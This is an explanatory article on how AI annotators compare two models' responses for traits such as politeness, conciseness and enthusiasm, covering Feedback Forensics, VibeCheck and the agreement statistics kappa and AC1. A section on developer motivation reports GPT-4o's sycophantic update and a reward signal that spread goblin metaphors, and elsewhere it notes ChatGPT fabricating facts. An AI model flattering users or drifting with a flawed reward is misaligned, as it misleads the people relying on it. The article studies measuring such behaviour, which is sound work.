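# How reliably AI annotators judge which of two language models is more polite, concise or enthusiastic

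## What AI annotators are asked to do when two models are compared

Language models that answer a question equally well can still differ a good deal in how they write it. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025, revised 2026) illustrates this with responses to a prompt about the acronym HTTP. Every model in the example spells out the acronym correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gives a short response, while the models from Anthropic's Claude family and the French company Mistral write more engaging responses, with more bold type and emojis. The Claude response is the wordiest.

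A conventional benchmark gives all of these responses the same mark. Findeis's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), describes such benchmarks as software that runs a model on test cases and compares the output with reference solutions. That works for labelling images or answering multiple-choice questions, where someone can write down the right answer in advance, but no one can specify in advance how polite or enthusiastic a response should be.

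One way around the problem is to have another language model, called an AI annotator, make the comparison. Many authors call it an LLM judge. Its input contains two responses and an instruction to compare them. The responses answer the same prompt and usually come from different models; together with that prompt, they form a response pair. The instruction is a principle, such as "is more polite" or "is more concise", and the feature of behaviour it names is a trait. For each pair and principle, the annotator returns one of four votes: response A, response B, both, or none.

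Findeis and colleagues compiled a standard list of 40 principles, sorted into format ("uses more emojis"), tone ("uses a more enthusiastic tone"), engagement and sycophancy ("compliments the user's question or prompt"), safety and harm ("refuses to answer the question"), and reasoning and justification ("is more factually correct"). They define a personality trait as a characteristic of a model's responses, such as writing style, that sets the model apart from other models and that people do not commonly regard as a capability, as they do coding skill. The list is somewhat wider than this definition, since most people would count factual accuracy as a capability, and they therefore also use the term "related behavioural traits".

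Picking the friendlier of two responses is easier for an annotator than giving each response a friendliness score that stays consistent over thousands of responses. However, each vote is only relative. An annotator can vote for A under "is more polite" when both responses are rude, as long as A is slightly less rude.

### Picking the better response and picking the more polite one

Annotators, human or AI, can do two different jobs with a pair of responses. One is to choose the response that is better overall. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard also known as LMArena, works this way. Visitors talk to two anonymous models at once and vote for the one they prefer. Voters don't have to define "better", so the method can be used for tasks such as creative writing, which have no reference solutions. But human votes are expensive, and many evaluators now use AI annotators instead.

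The other job is to pick the response that shows more of a named trait, whether or not the trait is desirable. With the HTTP responses, an annotator told to pick the better one has to weigh brevity against warmth, and its vote doesn't show how it weighed them. An annotator asked which response "is more concise" should pick GPT-5.5's, and one asked which "uses more emojis" should pick Claude's or Mistral's. Neither vote shows which response a user would like.

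Finding out how two models differ in behaviour requires trait votes. An overall preference combines length, formatting, tone and correctness into one choice, and the right choice depends on whose preferences count. Outsiders may be able to check whether a trait vote is right, although this is much more likely to be possible for "is more concise" than for "is more creative and original".

### What the votes are compared with

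A few thousand votes on politeness mean little until a researcher compares them with a second set of labels for the same pairs. Findeis and colleagues use two kinds of label for this and report each comparison as a strength, a score between -1 and 1. The score is positive when the trait votes match the labels more often than they would by chance, negative when they match less often, and near 0 when the two are unrelated or the trait rarely applies.

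If the labels are people's overall preferences, comparing them with the AI annotator's votes shows which traits people favored in a feedback dataset. Findeis and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, vote on all 40 principles for 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, collected between June and August 2024. Arena voters tended to choose responses that had more structured formatting (strength 0.17), were more verbose (0.16) or were more factually correct (0.11). They tended to reject responses that were more concise (-0.09) or more avoidant (-0.07).

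The link between a trait and people's choices varies by dataset. Politeness has a strength of 0.01 in the Arena data and 0.15 in PRISM, a set of about 8,000 conversations mostly about controversial and value-laden topics. Findeis and colleagues say that people "encourage" a trait when their choices correlate with it, but they state that this establishes neither cause nor intent. For example, someone who keeps choosing the longer response may simply want the extra information in it.

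A third dataset, MultiPref, uses a different AI annotator for each of the two jobs. Human experts, human non-experts and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo each picked the better response in the same 10,000 pairs, and Gemini-2.5-Flash then voted on the traits.

| Who picked the better response | Strength of "is more verbose" | Strength of "has more structured formatting" |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts (two sets) | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.22 and 0.23 |
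| Human non-experts (two sets) | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.25 and 0.26 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.38 | 0.29 |

All the annotators favour the same traits, GPT-4-Turbo most strongly, though its lead over the non-experts on verbosity is tiny. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the AI annotator may follow simpler heuristics than people do. The preferences and the trait votes in the last row also both came from language models, and these numbers cannot rule out that tendencies shared by the two models raised the match.

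The other kind of label always selects the target model's response, so comparing against it shows which traits that model has. A simple rule generates the label from the record of which model wrote which response, and skips any pair in which both responses or neither came from the target. Findeis and colleagues gave 500 prompts to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families and paired every response with one from the reference model, GPT-4o. For "is more verbose", GPT-5.1-Chat scored -0.85 and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 0.74, so GPT-5.1-Chat wrote less than GPT-4o on nearly all the prompts, and Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote more on most of them. Gemini-2.5-Pro was also more enthusiastic than GPT-4o, with a score of 0.36. The same procedure works on stored responses from a model that is no longer accessible, such as the version of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick that ran on Chatbot Arena.

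When a researcher studies a feedback dataset, errors can come from people's noisy preferences as well as from the annotator's trait votes. In a comparison of two models, a rule copies each label from a record of which model wrote which response, so the label involves no judgement. If the claim "Gemini-2.5-Pro is more enthusiastic than GPT-4o" is systematically wrong, the error must come from the annotator's votes or the choice of prompts. The prompts matter because the score describes a difference from one reference model on one set of prompts, and the models could behave differently on another set.

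### Why developers want to know

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that offline evaluations and small user trials had looked good, that some expert testers had felt something was off, and that no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. It adds that a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes had probably contributed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models from GPT-5.1 onward kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. A training reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured creature metaphors, and that personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The habit had also spread to responses without that personality, where users and employees noticed it before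 any evaluation detected it.

Trait votes address both halves of the sycophancy problem, since they can show that a feedback signal rewards agreement and that a new model agrees more than the old one. The goblins are harder to address because the 40 standard principles include "agrees with user even if factually incorrect" but nothing about mythical creatures. A fixed list covers only the traits that somebody has already thought of, so covering others requires a way to find new principles.

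### Where the method comes from

The use of written principles goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harms. Instead, a language model supplied the feedback, using a short list of principles they called a constitution. This was attractive partly because a developer who changes the objective can edit the list instead of collecting new human labels.

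Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, turned the procedure around. They start from existing preferences and search for the constitution that best reproduces them. Let p_o stand for the original preferences, c for a constitution, and p_M(c) for the preferences that a language model M produces when its prompt contains c. The problem is then to find

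arg max over c of agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n,

where agreement is the share of pairs with the same choice in both sets and n limits the number of principles. Their algorithm has a language model look at individual pairs and propose principles that might explain each choice. It groups similar proposals, keeps one per group, and tests each survivor by having a model vote on the pairs under that principle: first response, second response, or not relevant. Principles that reproduce the original choices stay. Those that fail to help drop out, as do those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs.

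*Feedback Forensics* builds on the testing step. It examines each principle separately, whereas the earlier work combined several into a constitution, and it adds the comparison with a target model. Most of its experiments use the fixed list of 40 so that results stay comparable across models and datasets, but the search remains an option.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* offers evidence on whether a model will apply a principle that goes against its default preferences. One experiment took human preferences from the AlpacaEval dataset and reversed them all, so that the "preferred" response was the one most people had rejected. When told to pick the best output, the annotator agreed with the reversed labels in 27% of cases. When given a constitution that the paper's algorithm had extracted from other reversed pairs, it agreed in 66%. In a larger run with all 648 pairs, the figures were 34% and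 61%. The gain appeared with GPT-4o, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

So a written principle can override a model's default preference, but how well this works depends on the model. The remaining third of the cases is hard to interpret, because a handful of principles never captures a set of preferences completely and the score does not separate gaps in the constitution from failures to apply it. Both models are also old, and the GPT-3.5-Turbo result is more a warning about weak annotators than a description of current ones.

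### Reliability and validity

An annotator is reliable if it gives the same answer each time it gets the same pair and the same principle. Its votes are valid if they measure the trait that the principle names. An annotator that always selected the longer response when given the principle "is more factually correct" would be perfectly reliable, but its votes would measure length. A spot check might miss the problem, because longer responses often do contain more correct statements.

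Findeis and colleagues found that votes for factual correctness tend to coincide with votes for verbosity, structured formatting, examples and confidence. They think these correlations are probably often real, but acknowledge that the annotating model's biases may exaggerate them. Collecting more votes from the same annotator would not show how much is exaggerated, because a consistent bias would affect the new votes too.

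The same distinction arises when researchers give language models human personality questionnaires. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) presents a framework for testing the personality of 18 models and claims that it is scientifically validated and reliable. In *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues concluded that models' responses to such tests fully meet none of six defining characteristics of personality. In *Personality Without Persons*, a study of the Big Five inventory (the standard questionnaire for five broad human traits), differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits collapsed into one, with correlations of 0.92 or more. Scores like these could repeat perfectly from one session to the next and still fail to measure five separate traits.

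Trait votes avoid part of this difficulty, because "is more verbose" describes a text and does not presuppose that the model has anything like a human character. But validity still has to be tested separately for each principle. Running the annotator again is enough to test reliability, but testing validity requires a standard from outside the annotator. For conciseness, a word count is a good though incomplete standard. For politeness or enthusiasm, the obvious standard is human judgement, although people do not always agree with one another either.

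## From a written principle to a vote

The annotator's prompt is the first thing that determines whether a vote under "is more polite" measures politeness. Findeis and colleagues use one prompt template for all their principles. It contains the principles and rules about ties and doubtful cases.

### One request to the annotator

The software first puts the two responses in random order, as "Sample A" and "Sample B", because the stored order is often not random. In the comparison of models, one model's response comes first in every pair, and in MultiPref 77% of the preference labels select the response stored second. If an annotator tended to pick the first sample and the order never changed, the first model would appear to show more of every trait. After shuffling, the same tendency produces errors in both directions, which tend to cancel over many prompts.

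The prompt first describes the annotator as an expert at checking which sample a rule selects. It then presents the two samples and a numbered list of principles, labeled "rules". The annotator must answer A, B, Both or None for each principle in JSON, a text format that software can read. It must add no other text, so the votes come without reasons.

Asking about several principles at once saves money because the two responses don't have to be sent again for every vote. The comparison of ten models with GPT-4o contains 4,971 usable pairs, so 40 principles require almost 199,000 votes from each annotator. Findeis and colleagues put the cost of all new annotations for this version of their paper at slightly under $150. However, an answer under one principle may affect the answers after it. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis and colleagues hypothesised that this effect is weaker for comparisons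 than for scores.

The template has no separate place for the user's prompt. Unless the text of each sample includes the conversation, an annotator has to guess from the response alone whether it "more strictly follows the requested output format". A missing prompt matters less for judging politeness and enthusiasm, although a cheerful tone means something different in reply to a joke than in reply to news of a death.

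If annotation fails, the software records the vote as invalid. An invalid vote counts for neither response, but the pair still counts toward the total, so frequent failures would make a trait seem to apply less widely than it does.

### The 40 traits

Findeis and colleagues compiled the list by hand from research into models' idiosyncrasies and annotators' biases, online discussions of how models differ, and traits that automatic tools had found in earlier data. They looked for traits that several sources mentioned, that had performed well in their own experiments, and that they expected to be informative. Some entries meet only two of these conditions.

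| Category | Number | What the principles ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 8 | conciseness, verbosity, structured formatting, numbered lists, bold and italics, emojis, mathematical notation, keeping to the requested format |
| Tone | 10 | politeness, enthusiasm, friendliness, empathy, emotion, optimism, creativity, avoidance, formal language, casual language |
| Engagement and sycophancy | 10 | engagement with the user, rhetorical questions, follow-up questions, humour, personal pronouns, compliments, agreement, agreement with false claims, reinforcing beliefs, reinforcing anger |
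| Safety and harm | 6 | harmful information, ethical considerations, offensiveness, inappropriate language, illegal suggestions, refusals |
| Reasoning and justification | 6 | factual correctness, confidence, examples, references, admitted uncertainty, conclusions without full reasoning |

Selecting traits that had already performed well probably makes the method look slightly better than it would on a random set, because traits that AI annotators judged badly were less likely to be included. The list also has gaps. Automatic searches on 1,000 pairs from MultiPref proposed level of detail, completeness and technical complexity, which Findeis and colleagues regard as potential additions. All three are close to verbosity but differ from it. For example, a long response can still be incomplete.

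Nearly every entry has a reference that discusses the trait or a related behaviour in language models. For enthusiasm, it is a Know Your Meme page about GPT-4o "glazing", or flattering, its users. These references explain why a trait is on the list, but the annotator gets the short phrase without the reference or a definition.

### Ties and traits that do not apply

Nine of the 40 principles describe something a response either does or doesn't do, such as "refuses to answer the question". The four possible votes suit these principles well. If both responses refuse, the vote is Both, and if neither refuses, it is None.

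The other 31 principles are comparative, like "is more polite", and fit the voting rules less well. The prompt reserves Both for categorical principles and None for principles that are "not applicable to the two samples". It forbids any other tie and requires a vote even when the annotator is unsure. An annotator that finds two responses equally polite therefore has no correct option, and can only stretch None to cover equality or pick a response with little basis.

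The card for the published votes, *Feedback Forensics Annotations*, by rdnfn, describes three outcomes: the responses differ, the trait does not apply, or the trait is equal in both. Under a comparative principle, the prompt gives the annotator no way to distinguish the last two.

Gemini-2.5-Flash uses different thresholds for deciding whether different principles apply. On the 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, it chose a side in 96% of pairs under "is more verbose" but in only 47% under "is more concise". The two phrases are close to opposites, so a pair that differs in one should differ in the other. The gap is in the same direction but smaller in the PRISM data, at 94% against 79%. Perhaps the model treats verbosity as length, which every text has, and conciseness as a virtue that two long responses can both lack. Formal and casual language show a similar split, at 46% and 12%. The figure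 is 42% for politeness and 18% for enthusiasm. The responses in the other 82% of pairs were not necessarily equally enthusiastic, because the figure also depends on how much enthusiasm the model requires before it considers the principle applicable.

People also have trouble deciding whether a trait applies. Two of the paper's authors labelled pairs by hand, answering that question first and then choosing which response showed more of the trait. They often found the first question more ambiguous.

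A forced vote does little harm if it is random, since random votes cancel out over many prompts. It does more harm if some other feature breaks the tie. If two models are equally enthusiastic but one uses more emojis, an annotator that settles doubtful cases by the emojis would report a difference in enthusiasm where none exists. The software can also query the annotator several times and keep only unanimous choices, counting a split vote as "not relevant". That removes many of the random votes, but it would not remove votes where the same feature breaks the tie the same way every time.

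### What a short principle leaves open

Findeis and colleagues acknowledged in *Inverse Constitutional AI* that an annotator has room to interpret written principles, which may be ambiguous or incomplete. For example, suppose a user pastes in a 900-word cover letter and asks whether it is too long.

Response A is "Thank you for sharing this! Yes, it is too long, so please shorten it! Best of luck!"

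Response B is "I would cut it to about 350 words, but you know this employer better than I do. Rebuilding the lab's database is a fascinating story, and I would love to see it open the letter."

| Principle | What the annotator takes it to mean | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| is more polite | uses courteous formulas | A, for "thank you" and "please" |
| is more polite | defers to the user | B, for "you know this employer better" |
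| is more polite | avoids rudeness | no winner, so None or a guess |
| is more concise | is shorter | A, with 17 words against 35 |
| is more concise | wastes fewer words | B, since over half of A's words are pleasantries |
| is more enthusiastic | uses exclamation marks | A, with three against none |
| is more enthusiastic | expresses interest in the subject | B, for "fascinating" and "I would love to" |

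Two annotators could read both responses correctly and still disagree on all three principles because they interpret the principles differently. For most real pairs, the different interpretations will probably lead to the same choice, since a response with less padding, for example, is usually also shorter. But the choice can depend on the interpretation when two models are polite in different ways. If one model habitually thanks the user and another habitually defers, an annotator that looks for polite phrases will pick the first on nearly every prompt, and one that looks for deference will pick the second. Both annotators would be highly reliable, and either result would be published as "is more polite".

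A longer principle can leave the annotator little to interpret. "Thanks the user or says please more often" does this, but it covers only a small part of what people mean by politeness. "Has fewer words" is clear enough that a script can apply it without an AI annotator. Annotators are most useful for the principles that are hardest to pin down in a phrase.

### Describing both ends of a trait

Describing what a trait's absence looks like gives more detail without requiring a full definition. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) treats a trait as an axis with a low and a high end, such as "Tone: low = formal, high = friendly". GPT-4o proposes these traits, which the paper calls "vibes", after looking at small batches of responses from two models. In a test on human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, VibeCheck found most of the differences that human annotators had listed,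 but missed that ChatGPT may fabricate facts.

The word at the low end of an axis narrows the meaning of the word at the high end. Response A above would probably rank higher on politeness if the axis ran from "curt" to "courteous", but B probably would if it ran from "presumptuous" to "deferential". An axis can also combine traits that vary separately. For example, a letter of condolence may be both formal and friendly, so it has no good place on an axis from formal to friendly. The Feedback Forensics list avoids this problem by having separate principles for formality and friendliness.

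VibeCheck also handles doubtful cases differently. Two AI annotators, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b, judge every pair of responses twice, once in each order. A score of 1 means that model A ranks higher on the axis, and -1 means that it ranks lower. A score of 0 means that the responses are equal, that the trait does not apply, or that the annotator's choice changed with the order. The system averages the two annotators' scores and rounds halves away from zero, so one annotator's choice decides the final score if the other's score is 0.

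The difference between the models is then the average over all prompts in the dataset D:

sep_score(v) = (1/|D|) × Σ v(p, o_A, o_B),

where v is the score for one trait, p is a prompt, and o_A and o_B are the two models' responses. This equals the share of prompts on which A ranks higher minus the share on which B does. Strength in Feedback Forensics works out to the same quantity when one of the two labels always selects the target model. In both systems, a pair without a winner adds nothing to the sum, whatever the reason. Mixing up "equal" and "does not apply" therefore leaves the final score unchanged, but forcing a choice between equal responses can move it.

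Dunlap and colleagues discard any trait on which their two AI annotators agree only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa below 0.2. This helps catch ambiguous descriptions that the annotators interpret differently, but it can't detect an interpretation that both share and most people would reject.

Findeis and colleagues ran Feedback Forensics and VibeCheck on the same ten traits, with GPT-4o-mini as the annotator in both. They wrote a low and a high end for every trait and measured how strongly experts' preferences in 1,000 MultiPref pairs were associated with it. The direction of the result matched for eight traits, and politeness scored 0.12 in both systems. Conciseness scored -0.25 in Feedback Forensics and 0.01 in VibeCheck, while verbosity scored 0.23 in Feedback Forensics and roughly zero in VibeCheck. Surprisingly, these two mismatches were on the traits closest to a word count. The test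 does not show whether the added descriptions caused them, because the systems also differ in their prompts and in how they handle order.

### Scoring each response separately

The other common design scores each response separately instead of comparing two. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, use it to study steering, a technique that changes a model's internal activations while it writes. Gemini-2.5-Flash scores each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expresses a target trait. Impoliteness is one of seven targets in the wider study, but the main comparison covers only four of the others, including optimism and sycophancy. The annotator records refusals separately, so they need not be counted as low scores.

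Unlike votes, absolute scores can show whether two responses are both polite, with scores of 80, or both rude, with scores of 10. But written scales have problems too. The instructions for scoring coherence, a separate measure, told the annotator to ignore factual correctness but also required that a response have no hallucinations to get the top score. Razdan and Balamurugan noticed the contradiction and had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, score 960 responses again under corrected instructions. It gave 872 of them the top score, which left little room to detect differences.

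Their check on the target scores is more relevant to comparing models. On a subset of 240 responses, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.89, yet some effects changed direction depending on the annotator. Because responses vary a lot, two annotators can largely agree about which ones are optimistic and still disagree about which of two similar systems is more optimistic on average. Humans have not validated either annotator's scores.

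Researchers commonly consider comparisons safer than absolute scores. *Who can we trust?* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that comparisons are more stable and closer to human judgement. Direct tests from 2025 and 2026 give that view mixed support.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) has the clearest result in favour of direct comparison. GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. When asked to compare the two responses directly, on a sample of 7,000 pairs, it nearly always chose one, even though the prompt allowed a tie, and its choices became substantially better. This suggests that lifting the ban on ties in Feedback Forensics might change less than expected, at least with a model like GPT-5. However, the experiment tested judgements of overall quality, and a model that can nearly always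 name the better response may not be able to name the more polite one.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found a much smaller benefit. Comparison did better than absolute rating at first, but the advantage came from where the scores fell on the scale and disappeared after recalibration. Comparison did not rank the papers any better. Both findings may be right. A coarse scale loses the most information when items are close together, as two responses to one prompt often are, and academic papers may vary enough for a coarse scale to separate them.

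Pairwise comparison worked poorly in software engineering. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) tested several annotation methods on pairs of responses and found that the best reached about 65% accuracy on code translation, while most scored below 50%. Many also changed their answers when the responses swapped places. The methods ranked similarly when they scored responses individually, which suggests that the annotators were limited more by their understanding of code than by the format of the question.

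*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), which studies properties of texts that vary by degree, reports the experiment closest to trait measurement. It compared a language model's scores with scores derived from people's pairwise comparisons, and selected pairs of texts that the two methods ranked in opposite orders. Four new annotators, who did not know which method had produced which ranking, called some of these pairs ties and agreed with the language model on all but one of the rest. People's pairwise judgements are therefore not necessarily a better standard than a model's scores, though this result provides little evidence about pairwise votes by an AI annotator.

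None of these experiments compared votes and scores for politeness, conciseness or enthusiasm, so the main argument for using votes on these traits is that comparing two responses is easier than scoring each one on a consistent scale. This is plausible, but votes also limit which models a researcher can compare. With ten models and 500 prompts, 5,000 absolute scores per trait are enough to compare any two models, while direct votes on every combination would take 22,500 pairs. Feedback Forensics keeps the number near 5,000 by pairing every model with GPT-4o alone, so a Claude response and a Gemini response never appear in the same pair.

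Using a single reference model also hides a known weakness of pairwise votes. An annotator may prefer a first response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. *Who can we trust?* describes such cycles as a pervasive problem, but they can't appear in data where every comparison is with the same reference model. If Gemini-2.5-Pro scores higher than a Claude model on enthusiasm, the votes can't show whether the annotator would also choose Gemini's responses over Claude's if it compared them directly.

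## How agreement between annotators is measured

An AI annotator judging which response is more polite can disagree with a person in two ways. The annotator may pick a response in a pair where the person thinks politeness makes no difference, or the two may pick different responses. Findeis and colleagues count the two kinds of disagreement separately.

Suppose an AI annotator and a person each judge 100 pairs. Both pick a response in 30 pairs, and in 27 of those they pick the same one. In 20 pairs only one of them picks a response, and in the remaining 50 neither does. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of judgements that match. There is one version for each kind of disagreement:

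relevance agreement = (pairs where both or neither picked a response) / (all pairs) = 80/100 = 80%

choice agreement = (pairs where both picked the same response) / (pairs where both picked a response) = 27/30 = 90%

Relevance on its own describes a single annotator:

relevance = (pairs where the annotator picked A or B) / (all pairs)

If the AI annotator picked a response in 40 of the 100 pairs, the relevance is 0.40. Votes of Both or None and invalid votes count as not picking a response.

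The same arithmetic applies when the second set of labels records people's overall preferences or always selects a target model. Raw agreement is then the number of matches divided by the total number of matches and mismatches. The Feedback Forensics web app lists this figure as "accuracy". The toolkit's code also has a metric named "agreement", which divides matches by all votes and can be far lower for a rare trait.

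### Correcting for chance

Two annotators who toss coins will pick the same response half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the improvement over chance, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. The usual way to estimate p_e is from how often each annotator used each label:

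p_e = (n_1A × n_2A + n_1B × n_2B) / N²

where n_1A is the number of times annotator 1 picked the response stored as A, and N is the number of pairs. If both annotators pick A 70% of the time, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

Findeis and colleagues instead fix p_e at 0.5 for their main results, which simplifies the formula:

κ = (p_o − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2 × p_o − 1

Raw agreement of 50% then gives a kappa of 0, 75% gives 0.5, and 0% gives −1.

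Random ordering justifies using 0.5 as the chance agreement. Suppose an annotator ignores the text and always picks Sample A. Because the software shuffles each pair first, Sample A is the response stored first in about half the pairs. The annotator's votes therefore match any other set of labels about half the time, even if all of those labels are for the response stored first. If a fraction a of the other labels are for that response, chance agreement is a × 0.5 + (1 − a) × 0.5 = 0.5 for any value of a.

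A kappa reliably above 0 therefore means that the annotator responded to something in the text, though not necessarily to politeness.

### What happens with the usual estimate

Findeis and colleagues recalculated their results with chance agreement, p_e, estimated from label frequencies. For the comparison of models, kappa was then 0 or undefined for all 400 combinations of ten models and 40 traits. This is because the data files hold the two models in a fixed order, so the label that always selects the target model also always selects the same position. Suppose the annotator votes for the target model in 90 of 100 pairs. Raw agreement is 0.9. The target label picks the target's position every time and the annotator picks it 90% of the time, so estimated chance agreement is also 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, and kappa is 0. Any other split of the votes also gives 0, except a unanimous vote for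 the target, which gives 0/0 and leaves kappa undefined.

The effect on MultiPref was smaller but still large enough to mislead. Because most preference labels there select the response stored second, estimated chance agreement ranged from 0.32 to 0.72 depending on the trait. Using the estimate instead of a p_e of 0.5 shrank the score for "is more concise" from −0.29 to −0.06. The published kappa with p_e at 0.5 is −0.44, which means people chose the more concise response in 28% of the pairs that had one. With a relevance of 0.66, a score of −0.06 implies an estimated chance agreement of about 0.34, only slightly above the observed 0.28.

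The lower estimate would be appropriate if both annotators had seen the stored order and each had favoured one position. The AI annotator never saw that order, so its votes could correlate with position only because the responses themselves differed. When the files store responses in random order, as the Chatbot Arena and PRISM files do, the estimate stayed within 0.013 of 0.5 on every trait and the choice of formula made almost no difference.

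### From kappa to strength

Kappa covers only the pairs where the trait applies. Strength also takes into account how many pairs that is:

strength = κ × relevance

With chance fixed at 0.5, and a second label for every pair, this reduces to a count:

strength = (matches − mismatches) / (all pairs)

On PRISM, politeness has a kappa of 0.26, which corresponds to raw agreement of 63%, and a relevance of 0.58. Its strength is therefore 0.26 × 0.58 = 0.15. In every 1,000 conversations, the annotator finds one response politer in 580. People preferred the politer response in about 365 of those and the other response in about 215. The difference is 150 in 1,000, which matches the strength of 0.15.

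The trait "is more offensive" shows why kappa is weighted by how often a trait applies. On the Chatbot Arena data, its kappa is 0.74, the highest of all 40 traits, because voters mostly chose the response that the annotator found more offensive. But the annotator found one response more offensive in only 70 of 10,000 pairs, so the trait's strength is 0.74 × 0.007 = 0.005. Ranking by kappa alone would put offensiveness first among the traits that Arena voters encourage, ahead of structured formatting, which applies to 7,082 pairs.

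| Trait on Chatbot Arena data | Kappa | Relevance | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| is more verbose | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| is more concise | −0.20 | 0.47 | −0.09 |
| refuses to answer the question | −0.75 | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| acknowledges own limitations or uncertainty more | −0.18 | 0.27 | −0.05 |
| is more offensive | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

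Findeis and colleagues prefer strength because they think widely applicable traits are more informative for most users. That is reasonable for summarising a dataset, but a developer worried about rare, serious behaviour would want to see the kappa for offensiveness, which strength mostly obscures. Refusals and admissions of uncertainty also have the same strength, −0.05, although voters strongly reject refusals, which are rare, and only mildly disfavour admissions of uncertainty, which are more common.

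Strength also depends on how readily the annotator decides that a trait applies, because relevance comes from the annotator. Conciseness has a larger kappa than verbosity in absolute value, but a smaller strength, because Gemini-2.5-Flash judged it relevant to half as many pairs. Without the kappa and relevance columns, a reader might conclude that voters care more about verbosity than about conciseness.

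### When one label dominates

The argument for fixing chance agreement at 0.5 holds for the choice between two responses but not for whether a trait applies, because shuffling the responses doesn't change how often an annotator votes None. For that question, Findeis and colleagues estimate chance agreement from label frequencies when they compare two human annotators.

The two authors of the paper who labelled pairs by hand agreed on whether politeness applied in 78% of their 101 pairs. Kappa was only 0.09. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement behind that figure:

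p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.78 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.76

The two people agreed on whether politeness was relevant in 78% of the 101 pairs, only two percentage points more than the 76% expected by chance. Chance agreement is so high because one label was much more common than the other. If both people used the rarer label at the same rate r, then r² + (1 − r)² = 0.76 and r is about 0.14. Each person would have marked politeness as relevant in roughly 14 pairs. To reach 78% agreement, they would have had to mark about three of the same pairs. They would have agreed that politeness did not matter in about 76 pairs, and disagreed on about 22 of the 25 pairs that at least one of them marked.

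An annotator that always voted None without reading the pairs would match either of these people about 86% of the time, more often than they matched each other, but its kappa would be exactly 0. Kappa is useful because raw agreement can be high when an annotator simply gives the common answer. A self-published test, *Reliability check on my own dataset's annotation layer*, shows this problem in labels for six yes-or-no features of Turkish story scenes. ChatGPT 5.5 reached 84.5% raw agreement with a human labeller, the highest figure in the test, mostly because five of the six features were either very rare or nearly universal. On the one feature that required inference, its kappa was close to 0.

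The same correction can also give good annotators a low score. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored 14 models on several attributes. They agreed on 13 of the 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, but the reported kappa was 0.00 both times because nearly every model received the same score. In the second case the formula actually gives 0/0, because when both raters give every model the same label, the agreement expected by chance is already 100%.

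Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear with two raters and two labels once one label accounts for more than about 60% of cases. For most of the 40 traits, the AI annotator votes None rather than picking a response in well over 60% of cases.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) gives figures for a balanced and an unbalanced question. When annotators picked one of two options, they agreed 72.1% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.421. On a yes-or-no question where only 11.8% of answers were yes, kappa was 0.411, which implies raw agreement of about 88%. Nearly equal kappas can therefore correspond to quite different rates of agreement, and Findeis and colleagues warn that kappas for relevance are not directly comparable across traits.

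### What critics of kappa use instead

The statistician Kilem Gwet objected to how kappa estimates chance agreement. *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains that kappa bases this estimate on all the ratings, although many of them were not guesses. If two careful annotators both conclude that politeness rarely matters, kappa attributes much of their agreement to chance. Gwet also argued that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5, according to *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*.

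His alternative, AC1, keeps the form of the kappa formula but estimates chance differently. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* gives the full version for Q categories:

p_e = (1 / (Q − 1)) × Σ π_q × (1 − π_q)

where π_q is the average share of ratings in category q. With two labels this is 2π(1 − π), which is highest, at 0.5, when the labels are balanced and falls towards 0 as one of them takes over. Kappa's estimate rises towards 1 in the same situation. If the two annotators use each label equally often, the two estimates always add up to 1.

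The table shows what this does when two annotators agree on 90% of pairs.

| Share of the commoner label | Chance agreement in kappa | Kappa | Chance agreement in AC1 | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.905 | −0.05 | 0.095 | 0.89 |

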